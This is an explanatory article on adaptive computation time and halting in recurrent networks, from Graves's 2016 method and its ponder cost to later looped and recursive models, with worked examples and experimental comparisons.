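# Adaptive computation time and halting in recurrent neural networks, from Graves's 2016 method to recursive reasoning models

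## Why should a network choose how long to compute?

Adaptive computation time lets a recurrent neural network learn how many computing steps to take on an input before it answers. In most networks, the designer fixes the amount of computation in advance, and it is the same for easy and hard inputs. Graves (2016) introduced the method in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* to replace this manual choice. The same name also refers to a different stopping rule in some small puzzle-solving networks of 2025 and 2026, including the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model.

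### One update, applied many times

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates it by applying the same learned function repeatedly. Each application is one recurrent step. Suppose the network reads the bits 1, 0, 1 and has to report their parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. The state needs only one number, which starts at 0. The function flips it when the incoming bit is 1 and leaves it unchanged when the bit is 0. The state becomes 1 after the first bit, stays at 1 after the second, and returns to 0 after the third. A final state of 0 means "even".

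In general notation, h₁ = f(h₀, x₁), h₂ = f(h₁, x₂) and h₃ = f(h₂, x₃), where x is the input, h the hidden state and f the shared function. In the simplest networks, f multiplies the old state and the new input each by its own table of weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a function such as tanh, which maps each number to a value between −1 and 1.

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step (weight sharing), so running it longer adds no weights. The small language model in *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, has 24,704 parameters in its recurrent layer, whether it runs for three steps or a thousand. The chapter also makes a comparison that a lot of later work relies on. An ordinary feedforward network sends its input once through a stack of layers. A recurrent network that runs for T steps is a feedforward network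 of T layers that share their weights, so running it for more steps makes it deeper.

A network can keep applying f while the input stays the same, so that each step only adds processing. Many recent language models work this way. In *Looped Transformers*, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) survey models that run one block of Transformer layers (the kind of layer in nearly all current language models) several times in a row. For instance, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) makes three passes through four layers, which gives twelve layer applications but requires layer weights for only four.

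Repeating a few layers can give different results from using separate layers, even at the same depth. Le and colleagues cite a comparison of two models that each ran 24 layers of computation and trained on the same amount of text. The model that looped 12 layers twice averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for the model with 24 separate layers. It was worse at plain text prediction, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40 (lower is better). Repetition is a useful way to add depth when parameters are limited, but how well that depth works seems to vary with the task.

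### What training costs when the chain is long

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new examples.

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so the gradient for each weight is a sum of contributions from those steps. Suppose the state is a single number, hₜ = whₜ₋₁ + xₜ, with h₀ = 0. After three steps h₃ = w²x₁ + wx₂ + x₃, and its gradient with respect to w is 2wx₁ + x₂. Step three contributes h₂ = wx₁ + x₂, step two contributes wh₁ = wx₁, and step one contributes nothing because h₀ = 0. Backpropagation through time computes this sum for every weight in a network. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Backpropagation Through Time* explains,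 it unrolls the steps into a stack, works backwards from the loss, and adds the contributions from every place where a weight occurs.

The sum above contains h₁ and h₂, so the computer must still have them when it works backwards. The standard algorithm stores the inner values of every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. One can instead store less and recompute the rest. Gruslys, Munos and colleagues worked out the best schedule for this in *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation Through Time* (2016). For 1,000 steps, it saves 95% of the memory and takes a third more time. Storing almost nothing would be much slower, because restarting from the beginning for each step back would take 500,500 forward steps instead of 1,000.

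Long chains also cause numerical trouble. In the example, each later step multiplies an early input's influence by w. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 0.00003 if w is 0.9 and nearly 14,000 if w is 1.1, so the gradient either vanishes or explodes. A common remedy for both problems is truncation, which cuts the gradient off after a set number of steps. Huginn, one of the looped language models in the survey by Le and colleagues, runs 32 passes on average in training but sends gradients back through at most the last eight. Memory use then stops growing with the number of passes, but running time still grows.

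### Parity, and the trouble with a fixed number of steps

Parity is easy for a recurrent network that reads one bit at a time. In *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026), single-layer networks learned to track it with fewer than 20 hidden units. Graves made the task hard by presenting all the bits at once. Each input was a vector of 64 positions, of which a random number from 1 to 64 held either 1 or −1 and the rest held 0. The network had to output whether the number of ones was odd. A network that takes one step per input gets only one step on this task, so it makes no use of the connection from one state to the next. One such network, with 128 hidden units, got almost 40% of the vectors wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

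The failure probably comes more from learning than from capacity. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that one hidden layer of N units can compute the parity of N bits exactly. The proof covers a different type of unit, and inputs without the zeros that Graves used as filler, so it doesn't establish the same result for his network, but it suggests that suitable weights can exist and that training has trouble finding them. Flipping any bit reverses the correct answer, and the number of distinct patterns doubles with each added bit, so a one-step network has little regularity to learn from. A network that takes many steps could learn the simple flipping rule instead.

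Suppose the network handles one filled position per step, so that a vector with one filled position needs one step and a full vector needs 64. No fixed number of steps suits both. If the designer allows 64 steps for every input, the average vector, with 32.5 filled positions, uses about half of them. With a limit of ten, the network can finish fewer than one vector in six. A trained network may well handle several positions per step, which would change these figures, but some vectors would presumably still need more steps than others.

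Experiments show that a recurrent network can fail when it has too few steps. In *Continuous Thought Machines*, Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) gave their own recurrent model 64 values at once and asked for the parity at every position. Models with 10 internal steps got about half the sequence right. Models with 75 or 100 steps reached 100% in some training runs, although results varied considerably with the random starting weights. The team also trained LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, of matching size. The best of these reached 67% with 10 steps, but their training became unstable with more steps.

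Waste is easier to see in a language model. Le and colleagues report that Huginn scores 58.5% after 8 passes, 64.7% after 16 and 65.2% after 32 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings. In a separate speed test, going from 16 passes to 32 cut its output from 380 tokens (word pieces) per second to 201. The extra 16 passes leave the outcome of nearly all questions unchanged. A model that could identify those questions and stop after 16 would save close to half its running time, which is the practical reason to let the network choose.

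### A whole number has no gradient

Gradient descent cannot set the number of steps in the way it sets a weight. Learned stopping rules usually start from the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.88 at z = 2 and about 0.12 at z = −2. A halting head is a small output layer that takes a weighted sum of the hidden state and passes it through a sigmoid to produce a halting score for that step. The sigmoid has a slope everywhere, so small changes in the weights change the score smoothly.

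The number of steps does not change smoothly with the scores. If the network stops at the first score of at least 0.5, scores of 0.20, 0.48 and 0.90 make it stop after three steps. If the middle score rises to 0.49, it still stops after three, but at 0.50 it stops after two. The slope of the step count is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jump, so gradient descent cannot use it to find which way to move. Graves therefore calls the total number of steps non-differentiable and trains the network on a substitute. The substitute also jumps wherever the count changes, but it has a usable slope between the jumps, and the training ignores the jumps.

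Earlier work had met the same obstacle. Schmidhuber's *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012) describes networks with a halt neuron that ends the run as soon as it becomes active. They are named after self-delimiting programs, which determine their own length while they run. Schmidhuber chose hard thresholds over sigmoids because thresholds keep most neurons inactive and let the computer skip them. With hard thresholds, no gradient passes through the halting decision, and Schmidhuber proposed finding the weights by a systematic search over programs instead. *First Experiments with PowerPlay* (2012) applied such a network, with one halt neuron and a fixed threshold, to tasks it invented itself.

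Graves also cites conditional computation, in which a network switches parts of itself on or off according to the input. This determines which units run, whereas halting determines how many times they run. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) describes gating units that need little computation and leave about 10% of a large hidden layer active, so the computer can skip the rest. In *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models*, Bengio, Bacon and colleagues (2015) made each on/off choice at random, with a probability given by a sigmoid. They trained those probabilities with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes a sampled choice more or less likely according to the loss that followed it. REINFORCE can handle whole-number choices because their probabilities vary smoothly even though the choices do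 not.

On a set of small photographs, their network matched the error of an ordinary one. With purpose-built code it ran in 2.0 seconds, compared with 8.3 for the ordinary network, but with standard code it took 10.4. Skipping arithmetic saves time only if the software actually avoids doing it, and the same is true of stopping early.

Random sampling gives noisy gradients, and Graves expected the noise to build up over a long sequence, where each decision to stop affects all the later ones. His method avoids sampling by using the halting scores to give each step a share of the answer, and training can adjust those shares gradually. *Learning to Reason With Adaptive Computation* (2016) describes the result as "a differentiable implementation of a while loop" (a while loop repeats a piece of code until a condition fails).

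Ideally the network would use the fewest steps that solve the problem. Graves remarks that finding this minimum in its most general form would amount to determining the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them, and hence to solving the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Graves's remark is a single sentence without a proof, and Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length, not its running time, so the remark is perhaps best read as a reason not to expect a guaranteed minimum. Graves instead adds a penalty for each step and trains the network to balance that penalty against accuracy.

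### Three questions to ask of a halting rule

The answers to three questions are enough to describe any halting rule. The questions correspond to distinctions that Le and colleagues make in their survey.

- What does the stopping decision read? It may be a halting score computed from the hidden state. It may also be the amount by which the state or the predicted answer has changed since the previous step, which requires no halting head at all.
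- How do the steps produce the answer? The network can answer from the state at which it stopped, or blend the results of all the steps. It can also run every step and afterwards pick an earlier result. The released code of Ouro, another looped language model, does this, and so its "early exits" save no computation.
- What trains the decision? The prediction loss can do it, if the halting scores affect the answer or the weight that each step's loss receives. A reward for stopping at a good moment is another possibility. Some rules have no trained part, only a threshold that someone sets by hand.

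A single neuron determines when Schmidhuber's network halts. The network acts on its outputs until then, and program search finds its weights. Graves's method instead uses a sigmoid score to determine when to halt, blends the results of the steps, and trains the score on the prediction loss plus a penalty for computation.

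## How does Graves's method decide how many steps to run?

Graves's method lets a recurrent network apply its update several times to one input before moving on to the next. Halting scores determine when the updates stop and how much each one contributes to the answer.

### Repeating the update

Graves writes s for the hidden state and h for the halting score. For one input x, the network computes s₁ = S(s₀, x), s₂ = S(s₁, x) and so on, where S is the update function and s₀ is the final state from the previous input. Each step also produces an output, y₁, y₂ and so on, which is a weighted sum of the state plus a constant.

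Each input includes a one-bit flag that is 1 at the first step on a new input and 0 at every repeat. A network adding 7 and 7, for example, should count the second 7 but shouldn't count the first 7 again at each repeated step. Without the flag, the update function would receive the same input in both cases.

Graves notes that each step could have its own weights, but then a network with more steps would also have more parameters, and it would be hard to tell whether the extra steps or the extra parameters had helped.

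The halting score at step n is hₙ = σ(w · sₙ + b), where w has one weight for each number in the state and b is a constant called the bias. The halting head therefore adds few parameters to the network.

### The stopping step and the remainder

The network adds each step's halting score to a running total and stops at the first step, N, where the total reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01, so the total has to reach 0.99. Olah and Carter (2016), in *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe this as a budget of 1 that the scores use up.

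Suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The running totals are 0.1, 0.4 and 1.1, so the network stops after three steps and N = 3. The scores add up to more than 1, so they can't be used directly as the weights of an average. Graves keeps the earlier scores and replaces the last one with the remainder, R = 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6, so that the weights sum to 1. The halting distribution is then 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

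The small constant ε allows the network to halt after one step. A sigmoid's output is always below 1, so if the total had to reach 1, every input would take at least two steps. With ε = 0.01, a first score of 0.99 is enough to halt.

The network can calculate all this while it runs. Figurnov, Collins and colleagues (2016), in *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks*, who adapted the method to image recognition, set it out as a loop. For a recurrent network, the loop looks like this, with the remainder starting at 1:

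1. Update the state, and compute its output and its halting score.
2. Add the score to the running total.
3. If the total is still below 0.99, multiply the state and the output by the score, add them to two running sums, subtract the score from the remainder, and return to the first line.
4. Otherwise, multiply the state and the output by the remainder, add them to the running sums, and stop.

The two sums are the averaged state and the averaged output. At test time the network can discard each intermediate state as soon as it adds that state to the sum. A softmax, the usual way of turning scores into weights that sum to 1, would not allow this because it needs every score before it can produce any weight.

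Suppose the outputs at the three steps in this example are −1, 0.5 and 2, and a final sigmoid turns their weighted average into a probability that the answer is "yes". The average is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.25, which gives a probability of 0.78. The third output alone would have given 0.88, so including the first two lowers the probability.

### Why average instead of sampling?

Graves considered having the network draw its stopping step at random from the halting distribution. In the example, it would return the first output 10% of the time, the second 30% and the third 60%. He preferred the average, which avoids noisy gradients and always gives the same answer for the same input.

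Graves assumes that states and outputs are approximately linear, meaning that a blend of two vectors also blends the properties they represent. This assumption can fail. For example, if a network stores "even" as 1 and "odd" as −1, an equal blend of the two is 0, which represents neither.

Averaging the states matters most when another input follows, because the next update applies a nonlinear function to the averaged state, which may be unlike any state the network reached in a single step. Averaging the outputs gives the same result as computing the output from the averaged state, because the output is a weighted sum of the state and the halting distribution sums to 1.

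Graves gives three reasons to think the assumption is mild. Other researchers had found that the internal vectors of neural networks behave roughly linearly, and that even adding and subtracting them can give meaningful results. Networks also train successfully under constraints that look harsher, such as randomly switching off units or adding noise to the weights. Finally, he expected the halting distribution to concentrate on a single step as training converged, so there would be nothing to blend.

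Later experiments are evidence against this last expectation, at least for larger networks. In *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017), Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov made image networks trained with a version of Graves's method stop at the first step with a score above 0.5 and use only that step's result. Accuracy fell by at least 5%, and they concluded that the halting distribution was not sharp.

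Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, found something similar in language models trained on a weighted mixture of the states from all steps. Using only the state at the stopping step made text prediction worse by about 0.2 bits per byte, nearly as much as the 0.24 gap between their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) and their smallest (140 million). Their heads turn scores into weights by a different formula from Graves's, but in both methods the loss scores only the mixture, so training does not specifically push any one state to be good enough to use alone.

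Averaging may also make results more consistent across training runs, a benefit Graves did not claim. In *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, Sapunov (2026) trained a small network on hard Sudoku puzzles, applying one Transformer layer up to 18 times with Graves's halting rule. Over three training runs, it solved an average of 56.9% of the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The same network averaged 53.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points, when it ran for a fixed 18 steps and answered from the last state only. Sapunov attributes this to the average smoothing out differences between individual steps. Three runs are few for estimating a spread, but the difference is large.

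### Putting a price on steps

Graves expected that, without a constraint, the network would keep computing for as long as possible to avoid making errors, so he added a ponder cost to the training loss. For one input, this is ρ = N + R, and for a sequence, it is the sum over all inputs. In the example, ρ = 3 + 0.6 = 3.6.

Graves would like to reduce N, but its slope is zero almost everywhere. The remainder R does have a slope, so he reduces ρ = N + R instead. Since R is always positive, ρ is an upper bound on the number of steps, and lowering it should tend to lower N too. Graves writes in a caption that rounding ρ up gives the number of steps, which would make 3.6 mean four steps, but under his own definition it means three.

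The penalty can differ even when the number of steps is the same. For three steps, it is almost 4 if nearly all the weight is on the third, but barely more than 3.01 if the first two scores add up to just under 0.99. For a given number of steps, the penalty is lower when the last step has less weight, which encourages the network to move weight to earlier steps. Graves hoped the network would concentrate its weight on a single step, but the penalty works against this unless the network can concentrate its weight on an earlier step and stop there.

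The full training loss is L + τP, where L is the prediction loss, P is the ponder cost of the sequence and τ is the time penalty. With τ = 0.01, the ponder cost in the example adds 0.036 to the loss. A higher τ penalizes computation more heavily relative to errors.

Graves found no good way to choose τ in advance. For his artificial tasks, he tried a grid of values from 0.0001 to 1 and trained 20 networks with each value. He suggests that a more principled choice would be possible if errors and computing time had a common unit, such as money, but in most applications they don't. He calls the method's sensitivity to τ a weakness.

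Newer models have the same problem. *LT2* (2026), which describes a family of looped language models, warns that a small change in the penalty can switch a model from running the maximum number of passes on every token to running only one. It gives this as one reason for training with a fixed number of passes.

A small penalty sharply changed how many steps Sapunov's Sudoku network used, and the result depended on when the penalty reached full strength. With no penalty, the network used between 16.4 and 18 of its 18 steps. A penalty of 0.001 from the start of training cut this to 3.7 steps, and accuracy fell to 3.8%, although this was a single run. When Sapunov instead raised the penalty gradually to 0.001 over the first 20,000 training updates, the network settled at 11.4 steps and kept its accuracy, at 57.0%.

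### How the scores learn

If the first score in the example rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the first step's weight also rises by 0.01. The second step's weight stays the same. Because the weights must sum to 1, the remainder, which is the last step's weight, falls from 0.60 to 0.59.

The averaged output therefore changes by 0.01 × (y₁ − y₃), the averaged state changes by 0.01 × (s₁ − s₃), and the ponder cost falls by 0.01. Dividing by the change in the score gives Graves's formula for the gradient:

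∂(L + τP)/∂h₁ = ∂L/∂y · (y₁ − y₃) + ∂L/∂s · (s₁ − s₃) − τ

For any other step before the last, its number replaces the 1. For any other stopping step, N replaces the 3.

- The output term measures whether the answer to this input would improve if the first step counted for more and the last step for less.
- The state term measures the same thing for later inputs, which start from the averaged state.
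- The final term, −τ, is the saving in ponder cost. It is the same for every step before the last and always favors a higher score.

In the example, suppose the correct answer is "yes" and no other input follows, so the state term is zero. For the usual loss on yes/no answers (cross-entropy), ∂L/∂y is the predicted probability minus 1, or −0.22. The first output is 3 lower than the last, so the output term is −0.22 × (−3), or about 0.67. With τ = 0.01, the gradient for the first score is 0.66. Because it is positive, gradient descent lowers that score. The same calculation gives 0.32 for the second score, so that score falls as well.

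Training can also make the network take more steps in the same way. The first two scores add up to 0.4. If training lowers their sum below 0.29 while the third score stays at 0.7, the total after three steps no longer reaches 0.99, and the network runs a fourth step.

The time penalty outweighs the prediction loss when further steps add little. If the second output is 1.98 instead of 0.5, it nearly matches the third, and the output term for the second score is only 0.003. The gradient is then −0.007, so gradient descent raises the score. If this continues until the first two scores add up to 0.99, the network no longer runs the third step. In effect, training keeps weight on a late step only if moving it to an earlier step would raise the prediction loss by more than τ per unit of weight.

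The score at the last step has a gradient of zero because that step's weight is the remainder, not its own score. In the example, the third score could be anywhere from 0.59 to just under 1 without changing the weights, the answer or the ponder cost. Training can still change the score indirectly, since the halting head uses the same w and b at every step.

The formula also compares each step only with the last step the network ran, so the gradient of the halting scores doesn't reflect whether one more step would have solved the problem.

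### The initial bias and the cap

An untrained halting head produces more or less arbitrary scores. If they are very small, the network may run for hundreds of steps on each input before it has learned anything. Graves offers two safeguards against this.

Graves started the halting unit's bias b at a positive value, 1. If the weighted sum of the state is near zero at the start of training, each halting score is about σ(1) = 0.73. Two scores then add up to more than the 0.99 threshold, so the network begins with two steps per input.

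The other is a cap, M, on the number of steps. When the network reaches it, it stops regardless of the scores, and the last step receives the remainder as usual. For example, if every score is 0.005 and the cap is 100, the first 99 steps use up 0.495 of the budget, so the last one gets a weight of 0.505. Graves set M to 100 in most experiments and to 20 for addition, where some networks ran for a very long time early in training. His trained networks ended up using far fewer steps than the cap allowed.

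The positive bias is a questionable default. Figurnov, Collins and colleagues set the bias to −3 in their image networks, which gives initial scores of about 0.05 and about 21 steps. Each layer in those networks has its own weights, so a layer that is rarely reached gets little training and stays useless, and the network doesn't learn to reach it. They expected recurrent networks to avoid this problem because they use the same weights at every step.

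Sapunov's network also uses the same weights at every step, but it had trouble learning when it started with few steps. Only three of nine training runs learned the task with a bias of 0, which gives two steps at the start, while all nine learned it with a bias of −3. Each set of nine had three runs for each of three sizes of working memory. Sapunov reports the same failure with a bias of 1, the value Graves used.

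Part of the reason is probably the blind spot in the gradient, since a network that stops after a few steps gets no direct evidence that many more would help. This can't be the full explanation, because the bias of −3 doesn't simply keep the number of steps high. In the runs that Sapunov followed most closely, which also used the gradually rising penalty, the network fell from 18 steps to between 5 and 7 within about ten training updates, and climbed back only later. Graves's tasks may also have needed fewer steps than hard Sudoku, in which case starting with few steps would have done less harm.

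### The jumps in the ponder cost

The ponder cost has a usable gradient but is not continuous. Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov illustrate this with a case where every score after the first is 1/3. The table shows how the cost changes as the first score rises.

| First score | Steps run, N | Remainder, R | Ponder cost, N + R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 4 | 0.333 | 4.333 |
| 0.323 | 4 | 0.010 | 4.010 |
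| 0.324 | 3 | 0.343 | 3.343 |
| 0.656 | 3 | 0.011 | 3.011 |
| 0.657 | 2 | 0.343 | 2.343 |
| 0.989 | 2 | 0.011 | 2.011 |
| 0.990 | 1 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

As the first score rises to about 0.323, the remainder shrinks and the ponder cost falls smoothly to 4.01. Just above 0.323, the first three scores add up to 0.99, so the network stops after three steps instead of four and the ponder cost drops abruptly to 3.34.

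When N falls by 1, the remainder rises only by the score of the step that has become the last, here 1/3, so the cost drops by 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. An early version of Graves's paper mistakenly described the cost as smooth, on the grounds that the remainder goes back up to 1 when N falls and the two changes cancel. In the acknowledgements, Graves credits five readers, including Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, with pointing out the mistake.

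The correction did not change the algorithm. When computing the gradient, the algorithm treats N as a constant and differentiates only R. As Graves, Vinyals and colleagues write in their slides *Learning When to Halt With Adaptive Computation Time*, "we just ignore that". The blog post *Adaptive Computation Time* (2018) notes that adding N + R to the loss therefore has the same effect on training as adding R alone, and that lowering R means raising the scores of the steps before the last. In *Adaptive Computation with Elastic Input Sequence*, Xue, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2023) describe this as an indirect way to minimize N, because the earlier scores rise until their sum crosses the threshold and N falls by one.

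This usually works for two reasons. Raising an earlier score never increases the cost, so the jumps and the slope agree in direction. The answer also barely changes at a jump, because just before the fourth step disappears, its weight is only about 0.01, and that weight passes to the third step. Figurnov, Collins and colleagues also ignored the jumps and found that they did not impede training.

The gradient understates how much stopping earlier reduces the cost. As the first score goes from 0 to 0.99 in the table, the cost falls by 2.33. The slope accounts for 0.99 of this and the jumps for the other 1.34, so the gradient leaves out more than half of the reduction. *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) makes a related point, calling the gradient biased because the cost acts only through the last step, and replaces the cost with a probabilistic one. *LT2* adds that the interaction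 between the two parts of the loss can cause sudden shifts in the average number of steps during training.

The discontinuity in Graves's cost also rules out combining his method with certain models that have random internal variables, such as variational autoencoders. Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov note that these models rely on a training technique that is valid only for continuous losses.

### Why not penalize the expected number of steps?

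Graves also tried a smoother penalty based on the average stopping time. Each score is treated as the probability of stopping at that step, given that the network has not already stopped, so the chance of stopping at step three is h₃ × (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂). The average stopping time then varies smoothly with every score, but Graves reports in a footnote that the networks learned to "cheat".

A network can run many steps while keeping the expected number low. It makes the first score high, but not quite high enough to stop, then holds the scores at zero for as long as the computation takes, and then produces a score of 1. Suppose the first score is 0.9, the next eight are 0 and the tenth is 1. These scores give a probability of 0.9 of stopping at step one and 0.1 of stopping at step ten, so the expected number of steps is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. The network actually runs all ten steps, because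 the running total of the scores doesn't reach 0.99 until then.

The tenth step has a weight of only 0.1 in the average, but the network can compensate by making that step's output larger. If the first output is 0 and the tenth is 20, the averaged output is 2, all of it from the tenth step. The network has then used ten steps of computation but is penalized for only 1.9.

The trick works only because the network averages the outputs of its steps. If it sampled its stopping step instead, it would return the first output nine times in ten, which would raise its prediction loss. With Graves's ponder cost, the same scores give N = 10 and R = 0.1, for a total of 10.1. A network can still lower this total slightly by moving weight away from its last step, but always by less than one step adds, because N counts every step in full.

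Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov describe the same failure in deep networks with several halting blocks, when training replaces the random stopping times with their averages. Wu and colleagues found the same kind of gap between expected and actual steps, but did not report inflated outputs. They trained on a mixture of all steps, with a penalty that pulled the halting distribution toward early stopping. In their 370-million-parameter model, the distribution averaged 3.74 steps out of a possible eight, but the model ran an average of 7.76 steps when each token stopped once its total halting probability reached 0.9.

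## What did Graves's experiments show, and was the adaptive part needed?

Graves tested his method on four artificial tasks and on text from Wikipedia. He compared networks that used the method with networks of the same design that took one recurrent step per input. He used a simple recurrent network for the parity task and LSTMs for the rest. For the artificial tasks, he generated new examples throughout training so the networks could not memorize them, and he counted a sequence as wrong if any part of the answer was wrong.

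### Three tasks that call for several steps

In the parity, logic and addition tasks, a single vector holds information that one would normally read item by item. Graves acknowledges that he designed these tasks to favor his method, since a network needs several steps to unpack such a vector.

On the parity task, adaptive computation time cut the mean error from almost 40% to below 5% for every time penalty of 0.03 or less. At intermediate penalties, the number of steps grew roughly linearly with the number of bits in the vector. Some networks with the lowest penalties slowed sharply beyond about 32 bits, and Graves thought this suggested they had learned an inefficient procedure. He suspected that a higher penalty made a network compute the parity of a larger chunk of the vector at each step and then combine the results.

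These networks may not have learned a general procedure. Banino and colleagues later used Graves's method to train networks on vectors with up to 48 filled positions, and those networks did no better than guessing when tested on vectors with 49 to 96. PonderNet, which uses a different loss, got nearly all of those test vectors right, so it is possible to learn a solution that works beyond the training range.

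The logic task also requires memory. Each input vector holds two bits and a list of one to ten logic gates. Each gate takes the two most recent bits and produces a new one. For example, if the bits are false and true and the gates are OR and XOR, OR gives true, and XOR combines that with the earlier true to give the answer, false. A sequence has up to ten such vectors, and the answer to each one is a starting bit for the next.

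An LSTM with 128 cells got about 20% of the sequences wrong when it took one step per vector. With Graves's method and a penalty of 0.01 or less, the error was close to zero, and networks with low penalties reached that level in only about 10,000 training iterations. A network that guessed every bit would get about 90% of these sequences wrong. Graves instead compares the 20% with 50% for random guessing, which is the error rate for a single bit, so his comparison understates how much of the task the one-step LSTM had learned.

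The number of steps only partly tracked the number of gates. Many networks with low penalties averaged five or six steps, close to the average of 5.5 gates. The number of steps rose gradually between five and ten gates, but some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate. Graves guesses that a network can learn up to about five gates as one combined operation and needs a step-by-step procedure beyond that. This would explain why the one-step networks began to fail abruptly after five gates, but not why some networks took so many steps on a single gate.

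In the addition task, an LSTM with 512 cells read up to five numbers, each with one to five digits, and had to output the running total after every number except the first. Graves reports that the adaptive networks solved this perfectly at every penalty he tried. For most of them, the number of steps grew about linearly with the number of digits. With the highest penalties, it grew by close to one step per digit, as he expected of an efficient version of long addition.

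### Sorting and Wikipedia text

In the sorting task, an LSTM with 512 cells read 2 to 15 random numbers, one at a time, and then listed their positions in order from the smallest number to the largest. Because the numbers arrived one at a time, the network had less need for extra steps. The error fell from about 12% to about 6% at the best penalty, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation. Most of the extra steps came in a burst near the end of the input, presumably when the network did most of its comparing.

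Graves wanted to know whether the networks would learn an efficient sorting method, in which the total work grows as N log N for a list of N numbers. The steps per number grew more slowly than the length of the list, but he could not tell whether the growth was logarithmic. Errors rose quickly with list length in all the networks. He attributed some of the difficulty to random numbers that were too close together to tell apart.

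The Wikipedia task was to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in raw text that included formatting code. An LSTM with 1,500 cells did about equally well with and without the method, and the adaptive networks took far fewer extra steps than on the artificial tasks. The learning curves suggested that the adaptive networks learned slightly more from the same amount of data.

The network took extra steps at the spaces between words, and more at commas and full stops. Uncertainty alone does not explain this, because the character after a full stop is almost always a space, which is easy to predict. The network also took no extra steps over the digits of two ID numbers, which are nearly random, so more computation would not help to predict them. Graves suggests that the network was preparing for the next word or sentence, and that halting scores could therefore help to find boundaries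 in other kinds of data.

The evidence for this is thin. Graves shows the pauses in a few sample passages, all processed by one network with a penalty of 0.006, and doesn't report how often they fall on boundaries across the dataset.

### How much depended on the penalty

Graves trained 20 networks at each of 37 penalties, for a total of 740 networks per artificial task. Training this many networks separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of the random starting weights, and both affected the results.

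The best penalty depended on the task. Parity needed a penalty of 0.03 or less and logic 0.01 or less, while addition worked at every value tested. Networks learned parity faster with a low penalty but addition faster with a high one. The penalty also gave only loose control over computing time. Networks trained with the same low penalty could take very different numbers of steps, although many of them solved the task.

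The method proved more fragile in later experiments than in Graves's. When Banino and colleagues repeated the parity task with ten networks at each penalty value, only a few values led to a solution, and even then the results varied greatly between networks.

Wu and colleagues tried seven penalties between 0.0001 and 1 in a looped language model with 140 million parameters and a cap of eight steps. With penalties of 0.003 or lower, nearly every token ran all eight steps. With penalties of 0.1 or higher, every token stopped after the first step when the halting threshold was 0.95 or lower. Only penalties of 0.01 and 0.03 produced step counts that varied noticeably from token to token. In that model, the penalty mostly selected one number of steps for all tokens, which the designer could have set directly.

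### Fixed repetition as a baseline

Graves's adaptive networks take more steps than the baseline and also adjust the number of steps for each input. Better results could therefore come from the extra steps, the adjustment, or both.

Graves's results support the first claim. On the logic task, a high penalty reduced the number of steps to one, and the networks then performed just like those without the method, so the halting head and the averaging gave no benefit by themselves. The five experiments don't test the second claim, because Graves did not train a network that took a fixed number of steps, such as five, on every input.

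Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018) made that comparison for parity and addition in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their baseline, Repeat-RNN, applies the update a fixed number of times to every input, then computes its output from the last state. It has no halting head, ponder cost or averaging, but keeps the flag that marks the first step on a new input. They counted a task as solved when accuracy reached 98%. The table gives most of their results.

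| Task | Choice of steps | Average steps per input | Training updates until solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | One step | 1.00 | Not solved |
| Parity | Adaptive, penalty 0.01 | 1.81 | 53,000 |
| Parity | Adaptive, penalty 0.005 | 2.03 | 356,000 |
| Parity | Adaptive, penalty 0.001 | 2.04 | 55,000 |
| Parity | Fixed at 2 | 2.00 | 22,000 |
| Parity | Fixed at 3 | 3.00 | 49,000 |
| Addition | One step | 1.00 | Not solved |
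| Addition | Adaptive, penalty 0.1 | 1.01 | Not solved |
| Addition | Adaptive, penalty 0.01 | 5.08 | 899,000 |
| Addition | Adaptive, penalty 0.005 | 6.74 | 988,000 |
| Addition | Adaptive, penalty 0.001 | 11.91 | Not solved |
| Addition | Fixed at 2 | 2.00 | Not solved |
| Addition | Fixed at 3 | 3.00 | 997,000 |
| Addition | Fixed at 5 | 5.00 | 514,000 |

Two steps were enough for parity, whether the vector had one filled position or 64, so the task evidently doesn't require a variable number of steps. The networks that Graves trained still took more steps on harder vectors. Addition evidently doesn't require a variable number either, because three steps per number were enough for numbers of up to five digits.

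The evidence that fixed repetition learns faster is weaker. Fojo and colleagues do not state how many networks each figure comes from, and the figures look noisy. With the adaptive method, parity took 53,000 updates at a penalty of 0.01 and 55,000 at 0.001, but 356,000 at the value in between, for no obvious reason other than chance. They also write that fixed repetition needed fewer repetitions than Graves's method. This is true for addition, where fixed repetition needed 3 and Graves's method 5.08, but the adaptive network with a penalty of 0.01 solved parity with an average of 1.81.

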